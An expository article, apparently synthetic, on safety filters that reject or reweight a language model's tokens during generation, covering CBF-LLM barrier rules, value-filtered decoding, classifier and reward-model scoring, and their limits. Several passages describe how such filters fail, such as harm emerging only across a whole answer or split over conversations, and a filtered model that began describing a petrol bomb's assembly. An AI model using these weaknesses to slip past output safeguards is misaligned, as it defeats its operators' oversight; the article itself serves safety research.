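# Safety filters that reject or reweight a language model's tokens during generation

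## How a language model picks tokens and where a filter can act

A safety filter for a language model sits between the model and the step that picks the next piece of text. It scores how each candidate would change the text so far, then removes or reweights the bad ones. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The baseline model is the one whose output the filter changes. The safe set is the collection of texts that count as acceptable, whether the concern is harm or something milder, such as tone.

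Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue of Keio University based one such design, CBF-LLM, on a rule from control engineering, where the same mathematics keeps vehicles away from obstacles. Other designs came from research on steering the topic and style of generated text. All of them act within the same token-generation loop.

### The generation loop

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 20,000 entries or more. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) illustrates this process with the sentence "It is a nice day.", which has six tokens.

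A token predictor G, which is the language model plus a little arithmetic, takes the text so far, x(k). It outputs the token distribution P(k) = G(x(k)), a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selector C then picks one token, t*(k) = C(P(k)). The program appends that token to the text, x(k+1) = x(k) ⊕ t*(k), and repeats these steps until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probabilities at each step depend on the prompt and every token added since, so changing one token alters all later distributions.

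The arithmetic inside G is the softmax function. The model gives each token t a raw score s[t], which can be any number, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P[t] = exp(s[t]/T) / Σ exp(s[t′]/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens; a high one narrows them. Suppose that the text so far is "The film was" and that the vocabulary has only four tokens:

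| Token | Raw score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top 3 only | T = 1, "dull" and "awful" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| funny | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| dull | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 |
| awful | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

A selector that always takes the most probable token (greedy search) picks "long" every time. More often, the selector draws a token at random according to P, and at temperature 1 it picks "awful" about six times in a hundred.

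Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a real vocabulary has a long tail of poor candidates that are individually improbable but together have a non-negligible probability. Top-K sampling keeps the K most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, as in the sixth column. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with K = 10, on the reasoning that one very unlikely word can spoil what follows because the training data contained no such mistakes. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, a variant in which the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

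Top-K sampling is already a kind of filter, but it selects tokens by probability rather than content. It also reduces the work a safety filter has to do, since scoring every token in the vocabulary at every step is slow. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter tests tokens from most to least probable and stops once K have passed.

### Measuring how much a filter changes

The last column of the table shows what a filter for positive tone might do. To put a number on the change, researchers use the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which compares the new distribution Q with the original P:

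D(Q‖P) = Σ Q[t] ln(Q[t]/P[t])

The divergence is zero when the filtered distribution Q matches the original distribution P, and it grows as Q puts more probability on tokens that P made unlikely. When a filter only deletes tokens and rescales the rest, the divergence equals −ln Z, where Z is the share of the original probability that survives. Deleting "dull" and "awful" leaves a share of 0.76, which gives a divergence of 0.27. The divergence would be 0.07 if the filter deleted only "awful" and 1.25 if it forced the model to write "funny".

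Deleting tokens and rescaling the rest also keeps the KL divergence from P as small as possible for a given set of deleted tokens. The rescaled distribution has a divergence of −ln Z, and any other distribution over the surviving tokens has that plus its own divergence from the rescaled one. Miyaoka and Inoue prove this for their filter, and Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove it for one that applies a different test to each token. However, the result covers only a single step. KL divergence doesn't measure changes in meaning, and an early deletion with a small divergence can still change what the rest of the response says.

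### Three places to intervene

Without touching the weights, an operator can act on the prompt, on the next-token step or on the finished response.

Acting on the prompt means adding instructions, rewriting the user's request, or putting a few worked examples before it for the model to imitate (in-context learning). This takes little compute, but it only makes unsafe output less likely, and nothing checks what the model then writes.

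A separate classifier can also read the finished response and block it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists several such tools, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two families of language models that check prompts and responses against a safety policy. Einbinder and colleagues observe that blocking a response does not determine what the user should get instead. A second model can provide a replacement by rewriting the response, but this requires another round of generation.

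The operator can instead discard the response and draw new ones until one passes. In principle this gives exactly the right distribution of acceptable texts, but it may take many drafts, a thousand on average if one text in a thousand qualifies. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) gave GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second, which had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. The unaided model succeeded on none of them, compared with 44% when their method acted on each token.

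The middle position works better here because the text is still unfinished. If the filter removes "dull" and "awful" from the example, the model draws another word, such as "long" or "funny", and computes its next distribution from there. It might continue with "long, but worth every minute". The filter only rules out some continuations, and the baseline model writes the rest as fluently as it can.

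Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, illustrate this with a sentence telling someone that everyone expects them to become a good researcher, "but this is not true, because". An insult seems almost inevitable, but the controlled text continues, "I think you already are". They rejected the simpler alternative of halting generation whenever a text turns bad, because they considered it so strong an intervention that it makes the baseline model's abilities pointless.

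That example is only illustrative, and the real output in their 2025 experiments is less tidy. Given the opening "I agree with you on", Llama 3 without the filter wrote about being afraid and not being able to do much. With one filter setting it wrote about attending church, and with another it wrote about hopes for an upcoming game. Both filtered passages dropped the gloomy tone, but they also changed the subject. Some of that change is due to chance, because random sampling produces different texts even without a filter, and single samples cannot separate chance from the filter's effect.

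Research on AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, offers some evidence that correcting an unsafe action works better than blocking it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tests filters for these agents in simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks. Filters that corrected unsafe actions did better than flag-and-block guardrails on both safety and task completion. However, training those filters required simulators that could reliably determine whether an outcome was safe, and nothing comparable exists for open-ended text.

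### What "user-specified" alignment means

Alignment usually means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In the filtering literature, it often means only using a filter to keep a model's output inside a set S of acceptable texts. Someone, perhaps the company that runs a chatbot, specifies S.

The set may concern harm, as in Miyaoka and Inoue's first example, the set of all non-toxic texts. Their experiments instead use the set of positive texts, so a neutral remark about the weather counts as a violation. They also imagine an operator who later adds a second filter to require that children can follow the text. Yang and Klein apply their method to formality in translation, to topics such as science and politics, and to verse.

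The same mathematics can steer a model towards benign or harmful text. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) gave a model the opening "The potato" and steered it towards positive sentiment, which produced a cheerful recipe. When they steered towards negative sentiment, the same model produced text calling the potato "a pretty bad idea" that could kill you.

"Safe" in "safe set" is a technical term from engineering. Whether an output in the set is safe in the everyday sense depends on who set the boundary and for what use. François and colleagues argue similarly that calling any AI system safe means little without specifying its use, because the harms people would accept from a classroom tool differ so much from those they would accept from a medical one.

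### The usual alternative: changing the weights

Most developers align their models by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. It commonly has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In training on human preferences, people judge the model's responses, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to predict the human judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model. An operator can add a filter to a fine-tuned model as easily as to a raw one. The filter's appeal is that the operator can change or remove it without retraining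 the language model.

### From blocklists to collision avoidance

The crudest filter sets the probability of every word on a forbidden list to zero before the next token is picked. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested such a list on GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts and 25 continuations of each. On harmless prompts, the list reduced the chance that at least one continuation was toxic only from 48% to 43%. Much abusive text contains no listed word, and the list blocks a word regardless of context.

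Researchers then turned to classifiers that read the text as a whole. PPLM, by Dathathri and colleagues, was among the first of these methods to attract wide attention. It uses a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activations three to ten times before each token, so strictly speaking it does not filter tokens. In the *RealToxicityPrompts* comparison, it reduced the 48% to 17%, but its test used a smaller set of prompts and ten continuations per prompt, which may make the result look better than it is. It was also slow, taking 14 seconds per continuation compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

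*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM. A small guide model predicts the next token twice, once as if the text were of the wanted kind and once as if it were of the unwanted kind. Comparing the two predictions scores every token in the vocabulary at once. The method then reweights the large model's probabilities by those scores and drops the worst tokens. FUDGE (2021) uses a predictor that estimates whether the finished text will have the wanted property, whereas earlier methods mostly assessed the text so far. When steered towards space as a topic, it produced the phrase "mysterious ship" although "ship" was not on its list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to words on the list.

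CBF-LLM introduced the comparison with vehicles in 2024. In a car with assisted driving, the driver proposes an action, such as a steering angle. A control barrier function filter checks the action against a function h of the car's state, which is positive where the car is safe and negative where it is not. For example, h can be the distance to a pedestrian. If the action fails the check, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted action, measured by squared difference.

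Miyaoka and Inoue apply this to text generation. The text corresponds to the vehicle's path, undesirable text to the obstacle, and the baseline model's token distribution to the driver's proposal. Their 2025 version replaces the squared difference with KL divergence. The filter limits how far h may fall from one token to the next, so it acts before the text becomes undesirable, much as a driver brakes before reaching the obstacle.

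Others have since taken up the idea. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies control barrier functions to the model's hidden states, so it intervenes inside the model and is closer to PPLM than to a token filter. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses barrier Lyapunov control, a related method from control engineering.

The obstacle is the weakest part of the analogy. A sensor can measure how far a car is from a pedestrian, and physics limits how far the car can travel in a tenth of a second. No instrument measures how far an unfinished sentence is from an insult, so somebody has to build h for text. A single "not" can also take a text from one side of the boundary to the other.

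## Turning an alignment goal into a score for unfinished text

Each time the model proposes a token, the filter must immediately score the unfinished text using only the prompt, the response so far and the proposed token. An operator may want responses to be cheerful or polite, or to contain no advice on burglary, but the filter can enforce such a goal only as far as a program, called the scoring function, can turn it into a score for unfinished text. The rule that acts on the scores cannot correct them, so the filter can be no better than its scoring function.

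A score for the text so far can misjudge the finished response, because later words can remove a violation or create one. Such a score is about right for slurs, since a response that contains a slur still contains it however it ends. It is too strict for tone, since a gloomy sentence can turn hopeful, and too lenient for instructions, which can look harmless for five steps and become dangerous at the sixth.

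### Building h from a sentiment classifier

The scoring function in CBF-LLM is the language-constraint function, h. It takes a text x and returns one number, whose sign shows which side of the boundary the text is on:

h(x) ≥ 0 if x is in the safe set S, and h(x) < 0 if it is not

Miyaoka and Inoue also expect the size of h to show how desirable the text is, because their filter compares each new score with the previous one. They concede that a perfect h is hard to build, and they start from existing text classifiers.

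For positive tone they use a version of RoBERTa, a language model that reads and classifies text but does not write it. Researchers at Cardiff University trained this version to label the sentiment of tweets. It returns three scores that sum to 1: s₋ for negative, s± for neutral and s₊ for positive. The language-constraint function is the positive score minus the larger of the other two:

h(x) = s₊(x) − max(s₋(x), s±(x))

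Suppose that the classifier gives "It is a nice day." a positive score of 0.80, a neutral score of 0.18 and a negative score of 0.02. The larger of the last two is 0.18, so h is 0.62 and the text is in the safe set. The table adds three more texts, again with invented scores:

| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a nice day. | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| It is a | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.75 |
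| You are clumsy | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.82 |
| You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations! | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The value of h lies between −1 and 1, and it is above zero whenever "positive" is the highest of the three scores. A positive score just above a third can be enough. For example, scores of 0.36 for "positive" and 0.32 for each of the other two give an h of 0.04.

The formula determines what counts as a violation. If a classifier scores a weather report 0.90 for neutral, 0.06 for positive and 0.04 for negative, Miyaoka and Inoue's formula gives it −0.84, which is outside the safe set. If h were the positive score minus the negative one, the same classifier scores would give 0.02 and the report would pass. An operator who only wanted to prevent insults would be better off with the simpler formula.

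The score also depends on the classifier's training data. At the strictest setting in Miyaoka and Inoue's 2025 experiments, the opening "I agree with you on" led to a string of hashtags that included "#lovely #fun #easter". They describe such output as unnatural but don't explain it. A plausible reason is that cheerful tweets often carry hashtags like these, so a classifier trained on tweets gives them high scores. The filter then selects high-scoring text even if a reader wouldn't call it cheerful prose.

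### Why fragments are hard to score

The filter takes a sentiment classifier trained on whole texts and applies it to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue warn that this may make the classifier less accurate. For example, it can rate "It is a nice day." correctly but misjudge "It is a". Even a correct rating can be a problem, because "It is a" is neutral and the filter counts neutral text as a violation. Their main experiment avoided this by using only openings whose first five tokens already scored as positive, but an operator with real users can't choose the openings.

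"You are clumsy" is a different case, because the classifier is right that the fragment is negative. The sentence may still become a compliment if it continues "but you have high aspirations!", but a filter that relies on h rejects "clumsy" first. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) present this as a weakness of the method in a Japanese-language conference paper, *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* ("Add-on LLM alignment"). Since h must stay at or above zero after every token, the filter cannot produce text that fails the goal midway and meets it by the end. Their example is a remark to someone whose future looks worrying but who is doing rather well in the circumstances. The same restriction would affect condolences, apologies and most stories. They suggest judging several tokens at a time, which they tried in later work.

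Reward models, which other filters use as scoring functions, can be even less reliable on fragments. Developers usually train a reward model r on pairs of finished responses in which people preferred A to B, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on finished responses may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones, because the training formula involves only the rewards of finished responses. Two reward models could give the same reward to every finished response, and so fit the preference data equally well, yet give completely different rewards to the first ten words. A real network will generalise from whole responses to partial ones, but the training doesn't control how. The proof is directly relevant to ARGS, a 2024 method that adds a reward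 to each candidate token's probability. *A Critical Look* proposes training on partial responses as well, giving each one the "preferred" or "rejected" label of the whole response it came from.

### Scoring the likely ending

A value function scores a fragment by how the response will probably turn out. Einbinder and colleagues give each finished response a label r, which is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and define

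V(x) = P(r = 1 | prompt and text so far)

where the baseline model writes the rest of the response without any filter. The predictor in FUDGE estimates the same kind of quantity.

Suppose that the text so far is "You are clumsy" and the goal is a positive remark overall. The baseline model continues with "but" 40% of the time and with "and" 60% of the time. After "but", 70% of its endings make the whole remark positive, and after "and" only 10% do. Then

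V("You are clumsy") = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

The current value is always the average of the possible next values, weighted by each token's probability. In this example, a filter that required a value of at least 0.5 would reject "clumsy". If the user's opening already included "clumsy", the filter would allow "but" and reject "and".

So the value function reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Whether "clumsy" gets through depends on how the baseline model usually continues the text. If it usually follows criticism with encouragement, "clumsy" might get a value of 0.8 and pass the filter. V also tends to be too cautious, because it is calculated as if the baseline model will finish the text alone, when in practice the filter can still block "and" at the next step.

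*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes a more lenient option, which is to score a fragment by the best response that could follow from it. "You are clumsy" would then score nearly as well as any other opening, because it could still lead to a kind ending. Checking every ending is impossible, so the method uses the condition that a fragment's score should equal the highest score obtainable by adding one more token. If this holds at every step, a fragment's score equals the reward of the best complete response that begins with it. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on whole responses and a penalty for breaking the condition on fragments of preferred responses. Earlier reward models needed a separate pass through the network for every token in the vocabulary to find the best next token, which ruled out this kind of training.

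Best-case scoring makes sense for a program that searches for the best response, but less sense for a safety filter with a yes-or-no goal. Almost every opening has some acceptable ending, including the opening of a guide to burglary, so the score would hardly separate good candidates from bad ones. A filter's score needs to reflect what the model is likely to write next, as V does.

### Training a value function

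V averages over every possible ending, so nobody can compute it exactly, and Einbinder and colleagues estimate it from examples. They take 5,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets and have the baseline model respond to each prompt many times. For HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, it writes 24 responses per prompt (120,000 in total). For BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, it writes 16 per prompt (80,000 for each dataset). A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then labels every finished response "safe" or "unsafe".

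The scorer is a small network that takes as input the baseline model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes from all the text so far and uses to predict the next token. In Mistral 7B, one of the three baseline models tested, this list has 4,096 entries. The first two of the scorer's three layers each turn 4,096 numbers into another 4,096, and the last reduces them to a single number, which a final function converts into a probability. The scorer has about 34 million weights, roughly half a percent as many as the baseline model.

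During training, every position in a response carries the label of the whole response, so the first words of an unsafe answer are labeled unsafe even though they are often harmless. Similar openings also occur in responses that end safely, and the network makes the smallest error by predicting the share that end well, which is V. The baseline model wrote the responses itself, which matters because training on text from other sources would teach the network how other people's responses end.

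Unsafe responses made up only about 14% to 21% of the data, depending on the dataset, so the training gives them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. It also penalises predictions that jump from one token to the next. The weighting helps the network learn from the scarce unsafe examples, but it pulls the output away from the true probability. This may partly explain the poor calibration, with an average gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. An output of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of a safe response. Einbinder and colleagues set their threshold separately, using held-out safe responses and a method that doesn't require accurate probabilities.

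The network classifies responses fairly well. On HH-RLHF, its average score over the first quarter of a response gave the right label 93% of the time, though the reported error rates imply that labeling every response safe would have been right 87% of the time. The network caught 70% of the unsafe responses from the first quarter. On BeaverTails, it caught 53% from the first quarter and 71% from the second. Accuracy barely changed between the beginning and end of a response, which suggests that most of the detectable evidence appears early. Some of it is probably in the prompt, which the hidden state also reflects. However, these figures use scores averaged over many tokens, while the filter has to act on the score after a single token, which is likely to be noisier.

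One of their examples shows what the prediction adds. A user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, and the response had reached "I can certainly provide some". The unfiltered model continued with "advice for those with a fascination for heists" and then points about planning, which the judge labelled unsafe. The filtered response continued with tips for people interested in jewellery appraisal. The two responses diverge at the word "advice", which is harmless on its own, so a classifier that scored only the text so far would probably not have rejected it.

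The prediction can also fail. When another user asked about petrol bombs, the unfiltered model declined and changed the subject, but the filtered model declined and then began to describe how the device is put together. The judge labelled the filtered model's response unsafe.

### What "no retraining" leaves out

Miyaoka and Inoue call CBF-LLM "learning-free" because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but somebody still had to train its sentiment classifier. For a goal that has no ready-made classifier, the operator has to collect examples and train one. For toxicity, Miyaoka and Inoue propose gathering toxic and non-toxic texts and training a model to tell them apart. The operator therefore uses the examples to train the scoring function h instead of fine-tuning the language model, and Miyaoka and Inoue accept that designing a good h is about as hard as building a good reward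 model for RLHF. However, if the operator finds a fault in h's training data, they can switch the filter off and repair it while the language model stays in service.

A value function that reads hidden states is less portable than h, which needs only the text and the probabilities of the candidate tokens. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't access its hidden states. The value function also describes how one particular model finishes its responses, so a new baseline model requires new samples and a new scorer. Einbinder and colleagues criticise fine-tuning because developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes. Their scorer has the same drawback, though retraining it takes far less work. They suggest that model providers could help by publishing value classifiers.

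In their Japanese paper, Miyaoka and Inoue suggest speeding up the filter with a lighter classifier, because h needs only the right sign, not a precise size. But their own rule requires each new score to be at least a set multiple of the current one, so the sign alone is enough only at the mildest setting, where that multiple is zero. In that paper they set it to 0.4. If the current score is 0.9, the next must then reach 0.36, and the filter would wrongly reject a token that a rough classifier scored at 0.30 instead of 0.40, even though both scores are positive.

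### Tone, topic and toxicity

Miyaoka and Inoue have tested positive tone more fully than any other goal. In the Japanese paper, they took the first five tokens of 100 randomly chosen Reddit posts and had Llama 3 8B continue them. The filter reduced the share of non-positive texts from 65% to zero. But the same scoring function, h, controlled the filter and scored the results, so this shows that the filter enforced its own score, not that readers would find the texts positive. When a different language model rated the output in their later experiment, the improvement was much less clear-cut.

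The same group at Keio has tried keeping a model on topic, with specialist advice services and educational chatbots in mind. In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, a study for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2026 conference, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka ran Llama 3 8B under neutral conditions and under conditions meant to disrupt the topic. They report that the filter was effective in both. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes or describe how they scored the topic, so it is evidence that the method extends to a second goal, but it doesn't show how well the method works there.

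Topic ought to be easier to score than tone. The earlier conversation establishes the subject, so a fragment seldom looks off-topic merely because it is unfinished. But a digression can look off-topic before its relevance is clear. If a physics tutor explains momentum with a story about football, the first few words would seem to change the subject, and a strict filter could stop the story there.

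Toxicity is easier to score in unfinished text than some other alignment goals, because an insult usually remains an insult whatever follows. Control theorists have used it as a test case. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats the model as a system that changes continuously over time and proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. The 2026 review *Deep learning from a control vantage point* describes a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers, which holds for almost every choice of the model's weights once the designer adds an adjustable one-token prefix.

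In control engineering, a function h is a "control barrier function" only if some permitted action always exists that keeps its value from falling too fast. These proofs address that requirement for a prefix that the controller can steer. They don't apply to a filter that must choose the next token from a fixed vocabulary, where every candidate may fail. They also don't establish that the classifier correctly identifies toxic text.

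### Harmlessness and written policies

Harmlessness is broader than toxicity. Einbinder and colleagues define it in a page of instructions for a judge model, so a written policy in effect determines the safe set. An answer is unsafe if, among other things, it encourages or explains harmful, illegal or highly unethical behaviour. It is also unsafe if it contains a slur, even one quoted as an example of what not to say, or specific criminal tactics that someone could act on, even in advice about preventing crime.

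The rule on slurs makes the policy easier to enforce on unfinished text, because no later text can make a slur acceptable. It also excludes from the safe set any lesson on recognising hate speech that quotes slurs.

Einbinder and colleagues revised the instructions after inspecting the judge's labels by hand. On a sample of 280 responses, balanced between safe and unsafe, they agreed with the judge 256 times, or 91.4%. They considered the other labels wrong, and the value function learns from labels with similar errors. The filter raised the share of responses judged harmless on HH-RLHF from 84% to 93.5%, but the same judge model graded the results. If the judge consistently mislabels some kind of response, the value function will probably learn the same error and the evaluation will miss it.

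The procedure could work for other written policies. An operator would give the judge the new policy, have it relabel the stored responses, and then retrain the scorer. The baseline model wouldn't need to generate new responses, because changing the policy doesn't change how it responds.

Policies can also supply the test questions. Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), presents SafeInfer, a method that adjusts generation while the model is writing, and HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions in 11 categories of policy violation. When Banerjee varied one of SafeInfer's parameters, the rates of successful attacks and excessive caution were both lowest at a value of about 0.5.

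Miyaoka and Inoue propose a reading-level filter as an extension but do not test it. Common readability formulas combine word length with sentence length. A filter could reject a difficult word as soon as the model proposes it. Sentence length is harder to score because it rises with every token until the sentence ends. A filter that used such a formula directly would push the model to end sentences early, which may or may not make them easier for a child to follow.

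### Combining several filters

Miyaoka and Inoue suggest connecting filters in series when an operator has more than one goal, so that a token must pass every filter.

The set of tokens that several filters all allow can be much smaller than the set any one of them allows. In the earlier example, "The film was", the filter for positive tone left only "long" and "funny", for a KL divergence of 0.27. A second filter that keeps reviews from discussing running time would, on its own, remove only "long", for a divergence of 0.64. Together the two filters would leave only "funny", for a divergence of 1.25, which is more than the sum of their separate divergences. Adding a third filter that required a solemn style would remove "funny" too, leaving no tokens.

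A shortcut can make the order of the filters matter, though in principle it shouldn't. CBF-LLM stops testing once K tokens have passed (30 in the experiments). If the second filter receives only those 30, it may reject them all, even though the next token on the list would have passed both. It is safer to apply every test to a token before counting it. The published procedure also continues until it has found K acceptable tokens and has no rule for when fewer exist.

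Value-filtered decoding draws up to 40 candidates and, if none passes, falls back to the one with the highest value. Drawing more candidates doesn't always help. At the most aggressive setting on HH-RLHF, the fallback rate was about 70% whether the filter drew 10 candidates or 80. With several goals, an operator would also need to define "highest value".

Einbinder and colleagues outline two ways to handle several goals but leave both for future work. The first combines the scores into one number, either a weighted sum or the lowest score. If a token scores 0.9 for friendliness and 0.3 for privacy, the average is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5 despite the low privacy score. Using the lowest score would reject the token. The second sets a separate threshold for each goal and divides the allowance for false interventions among the goals. An operator who accepts false interventions in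 10% of safe responses could allow 5% for each of two goals.

Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer trains several barrier functions together. The training loss adds a penalty for every barrier that a safe example fails, so a safe example must satisfy all of them, while an unsafe one need only fail one. This at least checks that the barriers leave room for the safe examples in the training data. Filters from different teams have not been checked together in this way. BarrierSteer can also combine barriers learned from separate datasets, but then it is again uncertain whether they leave enough room for safe text. Because it adjusts hidden states rather than choosing from a fixed list of tokens, it may have more room to satisfy several barriers at once.

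### Goals that fit badly

Truthfulness is a poor fit because the evidence is often outside the text. "The treaty was signed in 1648" and "The treaty was signed in 1658" have the same tone and style and differ only by one digit. A classifier can tell which date is correct only if it can identify the treaty and has access to its signing date. A judge model that labels training examples has the same limitation, since it can mark only the errors it can detect.

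A model's hidden states might help detect false statements. Einbinder and colleagues draw on earlier research that trained small networks on these states for that purpose. Such a network may pick up signs that the model is unsure, but it would probably miss a falsehood that the model learned as fact. Even a perfect detector could only reject the wrong date, because the right one must come from the baseline model's own candidates.

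Protecting privacy involves part of the same difficulty. A street address may belong to a shop or to somebody in hiding, and the two can look the same. Later text can't remove an address from the response, so the filter has to act before the address is complete.

Harm that emerges only from a whole answer is a different problem. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how to open all the fire hydrants in a town. The unfiltered response warns that tampering is illegal without permission, then gives authorised people a step-by-step guide. The judge labelled the whole response unsafe, but the early steps are to get permission and gather the tools, and each would look ordinary to a classifier of the text so far.

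A value function can handle such cases in principle, because its training labels apply to finished responses. How well it does so in long answers is less certain. On HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues found that the scorer ranked a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one 98.5% of the time for the shortest quarter of responses and 90% to 92% of the time for the longer ones, although the margins of error overlap.

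*RBCBF*, a method presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same concern and treats a violation at the end of a response as risk that has built up along the way. The paper argues that scores based on the latest few tokens give weak guidance when a hostile prompt keeps drawing the model back towards unsafe text.

Some harms don't appear within a single response. A user can spread a dangerous request over several conversations and assemble the answers. A model that writes job references may describe men as brilliant and women as hard-working, which a reader would notice only by comparing several hundred references.

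## Rejecting tokens by threshold and by rate of decline

The simplest filtering rule is a threshold rule, which rejects a token if the extended text would score below a fixed level. The barrier rule in CBF-LLM also uses the current score, and rejects a token that would lower it too much in one step, even if the extended text would still be in the safe set.

### Braking before the obstacle

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and h is the remaining distance. A threshold rule allows any movement that keeps h above zero. A control barrier function instead limits how fast h may fall, in proportion to h. If the car may use up at most half of the remaining distance each second, it can get no closer than 20 metres after one second, 10 after two and 5 after three, so it can keep approaching the wall without ever reaching it.

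In continuous time, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where the engineer chooses the constant κ. When h is large, the car may close in quickly. When h is zero, it may not fall at all.

Distance alone is a poor choice of h for a real car, because a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed cannot stop in time. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses adaptive cruise control as its example and sets h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car in front, v is the following car's speed, and τ is the time gap it should keep. At 25 metres per second, with a time gap of two seconds and a distance of 80 metres, h is 30. If κ is 0.5, h may fall by at most 15 metres per second. Speeding up lowers h just as a shrinking gap does, so a fast car has to slow down earlier. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), an early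 paper on the method, applies it to cruise control and to keeping a car in its lane.

A language model generates text one token at a time, so a filter needs a version of the condition for discrete steps. Miyaoka and Inoue took theirs from *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020), which concerns robots that plan a few steps ahead. If such a robot is only required to keep its planned positions clear of obstacles, it reacts late, because the requirement has no effect until an obstacle comes within reach of the plan. Planning further ahead would help but takes more computation. A barrier condition can constrain the robot while the obstacle is still out of reach. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated racing car that safely overtook its competitors. They also note that a stricter limit makes it more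 likely that no available action satisfies it.

### The barrier rule for text

In CBF-LLM, a token t may follow the text x only if

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ h(x)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. The right-hand side is the floor that the new score has to reach.

With γ = 0, the floor is always zero and the rule is a plain threshold, so any token that keeps the text in the safe set passes. With γ = 1, the floor is the current score, so the score may never fall. For values in between, each token may lower the score by at most a fraction 1 − γ of its current value. At γ = 0.8, for example, a single token can lower the score by at most a fifth.

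The floor rises and falls with the current score. At γ = 0.5, a token that would bring the score to 0.30 passes if the current score is 0.50, because the floor is 0.25, but fails if the current score is 0.70, because the floor is then 0.35. A lukewarm remark may therefore pass in a flat passage but fail in a cheerful one. Miyaoka and Inoue intended this, because they wanted to exclude tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone" as well as those that cross the boundary.

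At γ = 1, the floor never falls. The sentiment score cannot exceed 1, so each accepted token leaves the same room for improvement or less. A response that starts well can soon reach a point where almost nothing the model would naturally write scores higher.

At any lower setting, the rule slows a decline without preventing it. With γ = 0.5, a text that starts at 0.50 can fall to 0.25 after one token and to about 0.016 after five. Even with γ = 0.8, it can fall to about 0.05 after ten tokens. A response of ordinary length is long enough to become only barely acceptable.

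*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* objects to barrier filters in general because a text can obey the rule while staying arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small classifier error may hide a violation. Its remedy is a penalty that grows without limit as the score approaches a chosen margin. However, the paper works on an idealised model of a transformer, in which the controller adjusts the first token's internal representation and no tokens are sampled. A token filter can get a margin more simply by subtracting it from h. With a margin of 0.1, the filter applies the barrier rule to h − 0.1, and even at γ = 0 it rejects any token that would take the original score below 0.1.

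### What a text gains from slowing down early

The comparison with a car is weaker here because a car cannot stop at once and has to brake early, whereas text has no momentum. A filter with γ = 0 can wait until the model proposes a token that would cross the boundary and reject it then. As long as some other token passes, the filter can keep the score above zero without slowing its decline beforehand.

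Slowing the decline may still leave more good candidates for later steps, because more of the model's likely next tokens would cross the boundary when the text is already close to it. In Miyaoka and Inoue's 2024 experiment, two barrier settings rejected fewer tokens than the plain threshold, but their 2025 results show no consistent pattern. Staying further from the boundary also gives some protection against classifier errors.

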